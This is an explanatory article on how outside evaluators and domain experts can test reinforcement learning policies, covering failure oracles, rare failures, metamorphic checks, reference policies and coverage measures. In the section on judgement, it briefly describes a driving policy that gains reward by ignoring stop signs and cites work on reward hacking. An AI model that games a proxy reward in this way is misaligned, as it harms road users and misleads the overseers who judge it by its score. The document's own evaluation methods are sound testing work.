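# Testing large reinforcement learning policies, and how experts can evaluate policies they did not build

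## What a learned policy is and why testing one is hard

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Engineers have used it to train programs that play board and video games, control simulated and real robots, and drive cars, and to refine language models. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. In most current systems the rule is encoded in the weights of a neural network, where nobody can read it as they could read written rules, so finding out whether a policy is fit for use mostly requires running it and watching what it does.

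For a self-driving car crossing a town, the state is the arrangement of the car, the streets, the weather and everyone else on the road at a given moment. The state space is the set of all possible states. The car's cameras capture only part of the state, called an observation, which may miss a cyclist behind a parked van. The policy turns the observation into an action, such as steering slightly left and braking. The state then changes, and the car receives a reward, a number its designers intended to be high when the car drives well. An episode is one run, from the starting point until the car reaches its destination, collides with something or runs out of time.

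The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The return of an episode is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, so with γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

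### How a policy differs from a classifier

A classifier that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and suspect is comparatively easy to test, because each photograph has a right answer and the classifier's verdict on one doesn't affect which comes next. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, draw the same contrast between ordinary machine learning, which works on independent samples with explicit labels, and reinforcement learning, which works on the interplay of actions and the rewards they produce. If a driving policy lets its car drift into the left lane, it sees everything afterwards from there, so a small error can carry it into states that a better policy would never have entered and that it may seldom have met in training.

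Testers also have no single correct action to check each step against, because nobody defines in advance exactly what a policy should do in a given state (Kusari, 2020, *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). One competent driver may wait behind a bus while another overtakes it. *Unlocking the black box*, Simula's profile of the testing researcher Jørn Eirik Betten, calls this "a certain freedom to strategise", which tasks with a ground truth do not offer. Training adds further variation. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) points out that a policy's starting weights and the states it meets are both partly random, so policies trained for the same task typically behave differently. An evaluator who compares a policy step by step with a human or another policy will therefore find many disagreements that are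 not mistakes.

Testing is also hard because a policy's mistakes can take time to cause harm. Suppose a self-driving car picks the wrong lane at a roundabout and, half a minute later, has to cut across traffic to make its exit. If a collision follows, the error lies many steps before it. The rewards set by the designers may not help locate the error, since they often arrive only at the end of the trip. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy report on reinforcement learning, compares this to a course in which the final exam is the only graded work.

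Testers therefore need to examine whole trajectories, and there are very many of them. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) uses as its running example a highway car with four actions (turn left, turn right, go straight, do nothing). Over 200 steps, the car has 4²⁰⁰, or roughly 10¹²⁰, possible action sequences.

### Size

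An evaluator chooses only the circumstances in which an episode starts, not the car's actions. These circumstances are called the configuration, and each configuration is one test case. This leaves fewer cases to test, but still far too many to run them all. Kang and colleagues tested a driving policy called Roach in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic. They described each configuration with 66 numbers, which give the start and end of the route, the weather, the car's initial state and the positions of the other vehicles. If each number could take only three values, there would be 3⁶⁶ combinations, or about 3.1 × 10³¹. Twelve hours of simulation completed some 1,900 to 2,400 tests, depending on the testing method. At the faster pace, testing every combination would take more than 10²⁵ years, or more than 10²² years with a thousand machines. Even this grid would be very coarse,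 since it would include only three positions for a vehicle along a street, the two ends and the middle.

Richard Bellman named the general form of this problem the "curse of dimensionality". *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) gives the usual statement of it, which is that approximating a function of d variables on a grid to within an error ε, knowing only that its value cannot change too steeply, takes on the order of (1/ε)^d evaluations. The number of evaluations therefore grows exponentially with the number of variables. A pass/fail outcome does not meet the condition about steepness, because a shift of a few centimetres can turn a pass into a collision.

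Even a small task can have infinitely many states. In cart-pole, a classroom exercise in which a cart slides left and right to keep a pole upright, four continuously varying numbers describe the state, so, as Kusari observes, no amount of training can visit every state and action. Some configurations are also impossible for any policy to solve, and Betten and colleagues note that an unsolvable test gives no information about the quality of the policy.

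### Rarity

When a space is too large to enumerate, the obvious approach is to sample it at random, which works well on policies that fail often. The three policies that Kang and colleagues tested on 1,000 random configurations each failed 1.1% of the time (a car rocking its way up a hill), 1.6% (a two-legged walker) and 7.2% (Roach in CARLA). *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports failure rates of 1.4%, 6.6% and 12.8% for policies that park a car, balance a humanoid and steer a small car round a track. These are research benchmarks, and policies that anyone would seriously consider deploying should fail far less often, so methods that do well on the benchmarks have arguably been tested on an easier problem.

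Testing is harder when failures are rare. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid for 300,000 episodes to stay on its feet, after which it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. An evaluator who ran 2,400 random episodes would have roughly a one in fifty chance of seeing it fall. The researchers also found that getting a single failure by random testing could take more resources than training the policy. Showing with any confidence that a failure rate is below some ε takes at least 1/ε episodes.

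Passed tests are also poor teachers. Liu and Feng call this the "curse of rarity" and treat it as a separate problem from size. Their argument concerns the gradient, the direction in which a learning algorithm nudges the network's weights, which it estimates by averaging contributions from many samples. Suppose only a small fraction ρ of the samples is safety-critical, and the contributions of all the others average out to zero. The ordinary samples then add nothing to the estimate except noise. Write σ₁² for the variance per sample when the algorithm uses everything, and σ₂² for the variance when it keeps only the critical contributions. Liu and Feng prove that

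σ₁² ≥ σ₂² / ρ,

provided that the size of the contributions does not depend on whether a sample is critical. With ρ at one in a million, the ordinary estimate needs at least a million times as many samples for the same precision. They defend the proviso mainly for the start of training, when the network's weights are still random, so the million is better read as an illustration than as a measurement. Collecting crashes and discarding the rest would not fix matters, because near misses that the car escaped carry information too.

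An evaluator searching for failures faces much the same problem as the learning algorithm. Test after test passes, and the results don't show where to look next. The return often doesn't help either. If the designers penalised only collisions, a car that misses a pedestrian by ten centimetres scores the same as one that misses her by two metres.

It is also hard to handle many variables and rare events together. Importance sampling, a standard tool for rare events, runs risky cases more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference, but Liu and Feng note that its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Deep learning can handle many variables but needs frequent examples. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) describes the same problem and extends the concern from vehicles to robots and medical devices.

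### Judgement

Even with a complete recording of one trip across town, an evaluator cannot tell from the return whether the car drove well, because the reward is only a proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) states this formally. The true reward function, which expresses what the designer prefers, is too complex to write down exactly, so the system optimises an approximation of it. Zolfagharian and colleagues give the example of a car whose reward depends on arrival time. The car gets more reward by ignoring stop signs, and even with a penalty for unsafe actions, its total reward may still look acceptable. They therefore separate functional faults, where the policy breaks a requirement, from reward faults, where it scores too low.

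Bad proxies are common, at least in research. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight simple sanity checks for reward functions, applied them to research papers on autonomous driving, and found flaws almost everywhere. Reward functions in commercial vehicles may be better, but an outside evaluator has no reason to assume so.

Replacing the reward with an explicit rule is still difficult, because the rule can also misjudge a run. In the CARLA tests of Kang and colleagues, a run fails if the car collides or does not reach its destination within 200 steps. A car that ran every red light would pass if it hit nothing and arrived in time. One could add a rule against running red lights, but *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs one to get out of the way of an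 out-of-control truck coming up behind it. Whether that was right depends on how much danger it created for the people nearby. A driving instructor could form a view from the recording, but a rule covers the case only if its author anticipated it.

The people who can form such views are domain experts, who have seldom trained the policy themselves. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the usual process of fixing a reward by trial and error as slow, ad hoc and dependent on expertise in reinforcement learning that many domain experts lack. An intensive-care doctor may see at once that a recommended dose is wrong but not know which term of the reward function produced it, while the engineer who could change that term may see nothing odd about the dose.

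### What an outside evaluator may have to work with

An outside evaluator is a person or body that judges a policy it did not train. How well it can deal with these difficulties depends a good deal on what the developer shares. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigators by what they can obtain rather than who they are. Its typical example of an investigator with the least access is a regulator or response team that arrives after an incident.

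At minimum, an evaluator has black-box access, which means presenting situations to the policy and recording its actions. Much of the testing described so far needs little more. But passing these tests never proves that the policy has no failures. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that ruling out failures this way may take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples.

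Some evaluators also get internal values, such as the probability the policy gave to each action, or its Q-values, which estimate the return from each action. These show whether overtaking scored far above the car's other options or only slightly above them. They also allow an evaluator to group states that the policy treats alike. Zolfagharian and colleagues put two states together when, for every action, the Q-values fall into the same bucket of width d, which reduces the number of distinct states to consider. With the full weights, an evaluator can compute which small change to a camera image would change the policy's action and, for small networks, prove that certain errors cannot occur. Corso and colleagues caution that networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large for such proofs. An evaluator who has all the weights of a large policy may therefore still have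 to test it mostly by observing its behavior.

Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that testers who lack access to a policy's internals often have its training data. According to Xu and colleagues, a training log can hold the configuration and outcome of every episode, along with the observations, actions and rewards at each step. Testers can use this data to fit a model that predicts which configurations will fail, without running the simulator again. However, the logged outcomes come from earlier, less trained versions of the policy. When Xu and colleagues re-ran logged configurations with the final policies, 2.0% of the outcomes changed for parking, 7.9% for the humanoid and 10.0% for the track. Although the overall change for parking was small, at least 71 of the 132 parking failures in the log had become passes.

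A simulator lets the evaluator put the car in front of a skidding lorry without hurting anyone. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, a tool for testing policies, assume that the environment can be reset for a new episode and advanced by a step. They add that most simulator interfaces do not let the user set the starting conditions, and without that control an evaluator can do little beyond random testing. Where no adequate simulator exists and live trials would be unethical, as with many medical treatments, the evaluator may have only records of past human decisions. These records allow an estimate of how well the policy would have performed, but only for actions that people took often enough in comparable states. Records of dangerous states tend to be sparse because people try to avoid those states.

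*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also treats information and time as kinds of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access to the internals, source code and training data of the most capable language models is highly limited, and that outside access in general remains at the developer's discretion. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had one week, and Charnock and colleagues expect such short periods to often reveal only the obvious vulnerabilities.

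### The order of work

*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on safety-critical systems by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, starts with formulating the problem, then covers searching for failures, estimating their probability, and finally formal proofs, explanation and monitoring. An outside evaluator of a large policy can follow much the same sequence. The evaluator defines what counts as a failure, decides which configurations to test and how to measure test coverage, and then searches for failures. Estimating how often the policy fails in ordinary use is a separate step, because the search deliberately targets situations where failure is likely. If the policy cannot be run, the evaluator has to use past records both to find failures and to estimate their frequency. Domain experts then examine selected behaviour and question the policy about it, and the evaluator checks how reliable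 their verdicts are before basing a decision on them.

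## Deciding what counts as a failure

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a test passed. For a program that sorts names, a few lines of code will do, since anyone can check whether the output is in order. The oracle problem arises when testers cannot specify the right output exactly, and Gross and colleagues place reinforcement learning policies in this category. Betten and colleagues write the oracle for a policy π as

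O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π)),

where x is a test case, exec runs the policy from it and records the episode, and TC, the testing criterion, turns the recording into 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing TC.

### Returns and safety conditions

The simplest criterion is a threshold on the return. AgentFuzz, one of the testing tools that Kang and colleagues review, counts an episode as a failure if its total reward falls below a preset value. The evaluator needs to know almost nothing about the task except where to set the threshold. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) uses a small highway game in which a car gains 100 points for reaching the end of the road and loses 100 for a crash, with a discount factor of 0.95. The best possible return is about 30. A car that arrives safely but takes 50 steps gets 100 × 0.95⁵⁰, or about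 8, so a threshold of 10 would count that trip as a failure along with the crashes. A threshold of zero would catch only the crashes, which the evaluator could check for directly.

*Debugging a Policy*, by Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, explains why the testing objective can be simpler than the training objective. A driving policy learns to save time as well as to avoid crashes, but only avoiding crashes is a "must-have", and nobody can expect a learned policy to achieve the best possible travel time.

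A safety condition names an event that must not happen, such as a collision, a fall or a timeout. A program can check the condition without using the reward, but what passes still depends on how the condition is defined. Kang and colleagues count a run as a failure if their two-legged walker falls within 300 steps, so a walker that stood still the whole time would pass, and so would one that fell on step 301.

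Counting every collision as a failure also ignores who caused it, and some driving benchmarks add a rule for assigning fault. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), the tested car is not at fault if it was standing still or was hit from behind by another vehicle while keeping its lane. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a simulator built from recorded drives, uses a similar rule. Both rules assign fault mainly by positions and speeds at the moment of contact, so they can miss a mistake the car made a few seconds earlier.

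### Rules from domain experts

A domain expert can write rules about a policy's decisions. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* for the AI Clinician, a policy that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. They had no good simulator and no expert consensus on treatment, so they drew on clinical opinion and the literature to define four hazards. One is giving no vasopressors and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour to a patient with low blood pressure (a mean arterial pressure under 55 mm Hg). Another is giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose pressure is already above 95 mm Hg. An evaluator can apply such rules to a single recommendation without waiting to see whether the patient survives.

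The rules don't apply to most decisions. The situations in which any of the four hazards could arise add up to at most about 16% of the 984,269 decision points in the hospital records, so a bad dose at any other point would break no rule.

Such rules may also count good decisions as failures. The clinicians in the records broke the low-pressure rule in 53.7% of the 29,089 cases where it applied. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise relatively well, and that some of their reasons may be missing from the data. Either the rule is wrong for many of these patients or doctors undertreated about half of them, and it is impossible to tell which from the records alone. This casts some doubt on the researchers' description of the four hazards as "obviously" dangerous.

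### Comparing two tests

Metamorphic testing checks how two outputs relate, rather than whether one output is right. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) illustrates this with factorials. A tester who doesn't know the factorial of 20 can still check that a program's answer for 21 is 21 times its answer for 20.

Eniser and colleagues apply this to policies by comparing an easier and a harder version of the same situation. In their highway game, removing a car ahead makes the road easier. If the policy gets through the heavier traffic but crashes in the lighter traffic, the tester can tell that the crash was avoidable without knowing what the right decisions are, because the decisions the policy made in the heavier traffic would also have worked in the lighter traffic.

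More precisely, a state t relaxes a state s if, for every policy starting from s, some policy starting from t succeeds at least whenever the first one does, given the same random events. Let P(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails from s, and P\*(s) the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve there. If t relaxes s, then P\*(s) ≥ P\*(t). So if π fails more often from the easier state,

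P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P\*(s) ≥ P\*(t),

and some other policy would do better from t.

Estimating these probabilities takes many runs (Eniser and colleagues used 50 per state). A faster method fixes the simulator's random seed, so that chance events come out the same way each time, and compares one run from each state. But the policy has no information about how those events will turn out, so a decision that led to a crash under one seed may still have been the best choice on average.

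The highway game is small enough for the researchers to compute which failures were avoidable. On average, the full version of the oracle confirmed 553.2 of 588.7 faulty states (94%), and the version that needs less compute confirmed 71.2 of the 79.8 avoidable failures under its chosen seeds (89%). A simple rule that the policy should not change its decision when traffic gets lighter caught only 40.3 of those failures. In a lunar landing game, 98% of the failures reported by the version that needs less compute were also faults when the researchers allowed for chance. At least half of the policy's failures in that game were unavoidable, so a test that counted every crash as a fault would have included many hopeless landings. The share of unavoidable failures may be lower in ordinary use, since the researchers generated many of the test states by random moves.

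This oracle can confirm a failure only if it finds a harder version of the test that the policy passes. It misses a policy that crashes in both heavy and light traffic, so Gross and colleagues describe metamorphic relations as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. The changes also have to be small, because a policy will rarely fail a test that is far easier than one it has passed. Someone also has to be sure that the easier test is in fact easier. In the highway game, the other cars never change lane or speed, so removing one cannot make the test harder. On a real road, removing a car might make the test harder by letting a faster car through.

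Eniser and colleagues designed their relaxations by hand. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) automates the design for classical planning, where the rules of the task are fully known and nothing happens by chance. Its oracles found bugs much faster than oracles that search for a better solution, and combining the two kinds almost always worked best. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) applies metamorphic testing to robots that act on camera images and verbal instructions.

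### Failures that no policy could avoid

A bad outcome does not always mean a bad policy. Steinmetz and colleagues define a bug as a state from which the policy does worse than the best possible policy would. If V measures success on the testing objective, state s is a bug when

|V^π(s) − V\*(s)| > 0,

where V^π(s) is what the policy achieves from s and V\*(s) is the best that any policy could achieve. A crash counts against the policy only if a better continuation existed.

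Finding V\* is hard because it means solving the task optimally, and people train policies largely because they can't do that. In practice, an oracle can confirm a bug by finding any continuation that does better than the policy's own. Steinmetz and colleagues tried an oracle that searches up to two actions ahead and then follows the policy. In six planning domains where every failure was avoidable, it confirmed between 20% and 98% of failures, depending on the domain. So when an oracle finds no better continuation, that is only weak evidence that none existed.

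Their definition also does little to locate the mistake. If a car accelerates into a wall, every earlier state in that run counts as a bug too. In an example from *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025), that includes the moment the car turned a corner 27 steps earlier. Jain and colleagues therefore define a fault as a decision that can take the policy from a state where some policy could still guarantee safety to one where none can. They also count how many decisions would have to change to prevent the failure, which they think could help domain experts judge its severity.

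In their comparison of fuzzers, which are programs that generate tests by altering earlier ones, Kang and colleagues used a check that takes less work. They reran each failed test with a reference policy, a second policy trained independently, and counted the failure only if the reference policy succeeded. In random tests, the reference policies never failed with the mountain car or the walker, and failed 2.5% of the time in CARLA.

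If the reference policy passes a test, the test was passable, at least with some luck. But the reference policy can also fail a passable test, and the check then discards a real failure by the tested policy. If Roach, the tested driving policy, failed every test that the reference policy failed, the check would discard about a third of Roach's failures (2.5 points of its 7.2% failure rate). The true loss on random tests could be much smaller, but a fuzzer searches for difficult configurations, where the reference policy probably fails more often.

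Failures that policies share may also be the ones an evaluator most needs to see. Suppose two driving policies were trained in simulators where children never stepped out between parked cars. Both might hit a child whom a human driver would have avoided, and the check would then classify the test as impossible. Discarding doubtful cases is reasonable when comparing fuzzers, but an evaluator deciding whether a car is safe should keep them and show at least a sample to an expert.

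Using more reference policies reduces the loss. Betten and colleagues accept a test as solvable if at least one of a set of policies passes it, and score its difficulty by the share that fail. Regulators use a human standard instead. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes United Nations Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. The regulation forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and uses a simulation of a skilled and attentive human driver to determine which collisions were preventable. The simulated driver is in effect a reference policy, and it needs checking too. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) leaves checking whether its own driver model is appropriate to future work.

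Applying a formula takes even less work. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) labels a collision avoidable if, at some sampled moment shortly before it, the car had at least 5 metres of space to the side or more than v²/13 + 1.5 metres ahead, where v is its speed in metres per second. At 50 km/h, the distance ahead must exceed about 16 metres. By this test, 40% of the collisions found with CARLA's built-in autopilot were avoidable, as were 84% of those found with a learned controller in the same set-up. The formula does not explicitly account for reaction time or whether the car's sensors could detect the hazard. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) counts a collision as avoidable only if the sensors detected the other object for long enough beforehand.

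### A worked example: braking and a rear-end collision

Suppose a car is travelling down a clear street with a van close behind. The car's policy mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes hard, and the van hits the car. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) notes that a car may stop hard for an obstacle that isn't there, and that such a stop can cause a rear-end collision when cars follow too closely. Now suppose the car brakes just as hard for a child who has stepped into the road. The van hits the car in the same way, but the child is unhurt. Most people would blame the policy for the first collision but not the second.

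| Oracle | Braking for a shadow | Braking for a child |
|---|---|---|
| Return below a threshold, with a large penalty for collisions | Fail | Fail |
| Any collision | Fail | Fail |
| At-fault collision | Pass | Pass |
| Expert rule: no braking above 4 m/s² without an obstacle ahead | Fail | Pass |
| Metamorphic relation | Fail, if the policy passes a harder version | Probably no verdict |
| Reference policy | Fail, if the reference policy drives on | Discarded, if the van hits the reference policy's car too |
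| Better continuation existed | Fail | Depends on whether gentler braking would have been enough |

The return and both collision rules treat the two cases alike because the impact is the same. The expert rule distinguishes them, and it would count the needless braking as a failure even if the van stopped in time. But it would wrongly fail a car that braked hard for an ambulance approaching from a side street.

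Testing the metamorphic relation by moving the van closer would not expose the mistake, because the policy would still brake for the shadow. Adding a car ahead might expose it, if that car happened to cover the shadow and the policy drove on safely. The reference policy gives the right answer only if it doesn't make the same mistake about the shadow. The last criterion can be too strict. If slightly gentler braking would have avoided both hitting the child and damaging the bumper, the policy has a bug by the definition of Steinmetz and colleagues, even though most driving instructors would consider its driving acceptable.

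The evaluator should also check whether the simulated van could brake. Some simulators replay recorded traffic, so the van follows its original path whatever the car in front does. Li and colleagues found that this replay inflates collision rates but undercounts the collisions that the tested car causes.

### What experts should settle before testing

A program can detect a collision or run a reference policy without an expert's help, but experts need to decide which outcomes count as harm, where to set thresholds and which exceptions apply. In the braking example, a driving instructor might set the limit of 4 m/s² and list the things worth braking for. Festor and colleagues noted beside their sepsis rules that no clear threshold defines low or high blood pressure, and that some patients, such as those with traumatic brain injuries, may need high blood pressure.

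Experts will sometimes disagree about what counts as a failure, and the amount of disagreement should be measured separately. One way to handle it is to use the majority view. For an experiment in a simulated intensive care unit, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* used unsafe recommendations designed to seem inappropriate to most clinicians, which an independent panel of specialists then validated. The researchers acknowledge that critics could call these labels subjective, since sepsis treatment has no ground truth. They also acknowledge that an unusual dose could be right for some patients, a possibility that a majority label hides.

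Festor and colleagues instead ran their comparison over a range of blood pressure thresholds, so their finding did not depend on one contested value. The AI Clinician made consistently fewer unsafe decisions than the human clinicians on three of the four hazards, with no significant difference on the fourth.

An evaluator can extend this to a whole failure definition. Each expert separately writes down thresholds, exceptions and verdicts, with reasons, on a few borderline cases such as the shadow and the child. They need to do this before the first test, because once results are in, it is easy to find a threshold that gives the answer someone wants. The evaluator keeps every version, scores each episode under all of them, and marks an episode as disputed if the versions classify it differently. If the policy is acceptable even under the strictest version, the disagreement doesn't affect the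 decision. If it passes only under the most lenient one, the evaluator should tell whoever makes the decision.

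## Planning the tests and measuring coverage

After defining failure, the evaluator must choose which configurations to run and measure how much those tests reach. Testers call this coverage, and use the word for both the configurations that start episodes and the states the policy visits during them.

Configuration coverage depends only on the list of tests, so an evaluator can calculate it before running any of them. State coverage also depends on the policy. In cart-pole, suppose a tester divides the permitted pole angles, from 12 degrees left of vertical to 12 degrees right, into ten equal bins. A good policy that never lets the pole lean more than 2.4 degrees visits only the two middle bins, for a state coverage of 20%. On the same configurations, a poor policy that drops the pole sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right visits all ten bins, for a state coverage of 100%.

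Retraining also changes state coverage, because a retrained car may take a different lane from the same starting point and meet traffic that the earlier version never met. The evaluator can reuse the configurations but has to measure state coverage again.

### Cells and combinations

The simplest measure divides the range of each setting into bins, which together form a grid, and reports the share of grid cells that contain at least one test. If N random tests fall independently and evenly over K cells, the expected share is

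1 − (1 − 1/K)^N.

Suppose an evaluator runs 2,000 random tests and divides the range of each setting into ten bins. Kang and colleagues completed about that many tests in CARLA in twelve hours.

| Settings in the grid | Cells | Expected share visited |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | almost 100% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 86% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 18% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 2% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.2% |
| 66 (as in CARLA) | 10⁶⁶ | about 2 × 10⁻⁶¹ % |

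Placing the tests more cleverly would hardly help, because 2,000 tests can cover at most 2,000 cells, which is 20% of the grid with four settings and 2% with five.

Testers can avoid the collapse by counting only small combinations. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines t-way coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of t values that appear in a set of tests. For t = 2, one combination might be heavy rain with a start at a junction. With 66 settings there are 2,145 pairs of settings, each with 100 cells. The 2,000 random tests would cover almost 100% of the cells for pairs, 86% for triples, 18% for groups of four and practically none of the full grid. A coverage figure means little unless the tester also states t and the number of bins.

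Full pairwise coverage means that every pair of binned values occurred together in at least one test. The tests will have exposed a crash that happens whenever there is heavy rain at a junction, but they will probably have missed one that also requires low sun and a cyclist on the left. The policy may still fail on a combination of bins that has been covered, because a passed test checks only one of the configurations in that combination.

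### Measures based on states and neurons

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists several measures designed for reinforcement learning.

| Measure | What it counts | What a score of 100% would show |
|---|---|---|
| State boundary coverage | Limits of the state ranges that the tests reach | The tests went to the extremes of what training explored |
| k-multisection state coverage | Sections that the tests enter, after dividing those ranges into equal parts | The tests entered every section at least once |
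| State-action coverage | Distinct pairs of state and action | The policy took every action in every state |
| Neuron coverage | Neurons whose output passes a threshold | Every neuron was active in at least one test |

The state ranges come from training, so if no training episode included snow, tests without snow can still score 100%. State-action coverage can be low even when the tests reach every state. If a policy has four actions to choose from and always takes the same one in a given state, it would score only 25% after visiting every state.

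Neuron coverage requires access to the network's internals, and it measures activity in the network rather than the situations in which the policy was tested. *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL* calls the adequacy of tests for learned policies an open question, and notes recent findings that raising neuron coverage does not necessarily help and might even be harmful. Kang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that state coverage correlates only weakly with crashes, and *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024) found that using state coverage to guide one fuzzer did not help it find more faults. A high score on any of these measures is evidence of what the tests covered, and an evaluator shouldn't present it as evidence that the policy is safe.

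### What a two-dimensional map hides

Another way to avoid the collapse is to reduce the state space to two dimensions before counting cells. Kusari proposed this in 2020, using t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional data as a flat map on which close neighbours should stay close. The procedure lays a grid over the map of the visited states and reports the share of cells that contain a state. Kusari demonstrated it on cart-pole and a highway driving task, and named it Approximate Pseudo-Coverage because it does not measure actual coverage.

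The "pseudo" matters because the map contains only states that the policy has already visited, so a region it never entered can't lower the score. A high share therefore shows only that the visited states are well spread across a map built from those same states. Adding new states also requires a new map, which makes scores from two rounds of testing hard to compare.

The map can also distort the states it does contain. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same constant to every squared distance in the data leaves the set of possible maps unchanged. If two pairs of points have squared distances of 1 and 4, the second pair is twice as far apart as the first. Adding 100 to each squared distance makes the second pair only about 1.5% farther apart than the first, yet t-SNE can produce exactly the same map. A tester who sees well-separated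 clusters on the map therefore cannot conclude that the policy visited clearly different kinds of state.

Outliers are a greater worry for safety. Bergam and colleagues prove that, with many points, no final t-SNE map can separate one point from the others by more than roughly 3.3 times the width of the rest of the map, however remote the point was in the data. In practice the separation seldom exceeded 0.2 times that width. When they mapped 5,050 financial transactions, of which 50 were fraudulent, t-SNE placed the frauds among the legitimate transactions. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, mostly kept the frauds separate. The experiments did not involve policies, but a t-SNE map could similarly place an unusual state, such as a car sliding sideways across a tram track, among ordinary ones.

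The survey also describes a projection method for measuring the coverage of driving tests. It selects the features that most affect safety, projects the scenarios onto a plane, and divides the area that the tests span by the total area. Choosing features by their effect on safety makes the result more relevant, but the spanned area can include much untested space between tests.

### Counting kinds of failure

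After the tests have run, an evaluator can count how many kinds of failure they exposed. Kang and colleagues did this in two ways. Input diversity is the number of clusters among the configurations that led to failure, and output diversity is the number of clusters among the trajectories, such as the sequence of positions before a fall. They simplified the data with PCA and chose the number of clusters by the silhouette score, which for each point is

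(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the clusters are tight and well separated.

The two counts can rank test methods in opposite orders. On the two-legged walker, a fuzzer called SeqDivFuzz, which abandons runs that look too much like earlier ones, averaged 8.0 clusters of configurations but only 2.0 of behaviour. Random testing averaged 2.0 and 15.8. The walker failed in much the same way across the varied terrain SeqDivFuzz found, while random testing found many different ways of failing from similar configurations. The number of failures is also a poor guide to their variety. In CARLA, the fuzzer MDPFuzz found an average of 291 distinct failures, which formed 2.0 behaviour clusters, while random testing found 157, which formed 6.2.

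These counts are rough. A silhouette score requires at least two clusters, so a result of 2.0 may mean only that the failures had no clear groups. The average of 8.0 came from five runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation about three quarters of the average. The researchers also examined a sample of the walker's falls and found that those from one cluster tipped forwards and those from another tipped backwards. This is encouraging, but they illustrate it with only four falls.

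A tester who sorts failures into six behaviour clusters can claim to have found about six kinds of failure under that method of grouping, but can't rule out others. Different fuzzers reached failures from starting points that barely overlapped, so each fuzzer missed most of what the others found.

### Spreading the tests

Before any results are in, spreading the tests out is a sensible default. Chen and colleagues introduced adaptive random testing for ordinary software. It assumes that failures lie together in connected regions, as do passes, so if every test so far has passed, the next one should be far from all of them. If failures fill a single stretch covering 5% of one setting's range, twenty evenly spaced tests are certain to hit it, while twenty random tests have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of missing it.

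Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combine even spacing with knowledge of which tasks are hard. Their method, Prior Random Testing, looks for the place furthest from any earlier test. The steps below apply it to one setting that runs from 0 to 1, with earlier tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7.

1. The gaps between neighbouring tests are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The widest lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and a test at its midpoint, 0.5, would be 0.2 from its nearest neighbours.
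2. A test at the upper end of the range, 1, would be 0.3 from its nearest neighbour. That is further, so the next test goes at 1.
3. With 1 occupied, the best remaining place is 0.5, so the following test goes there.

The method tends to place tests at the ends of the range because a test there can be the full width of a gap from the nearest other test, while a test between two others can be at most half the width away.

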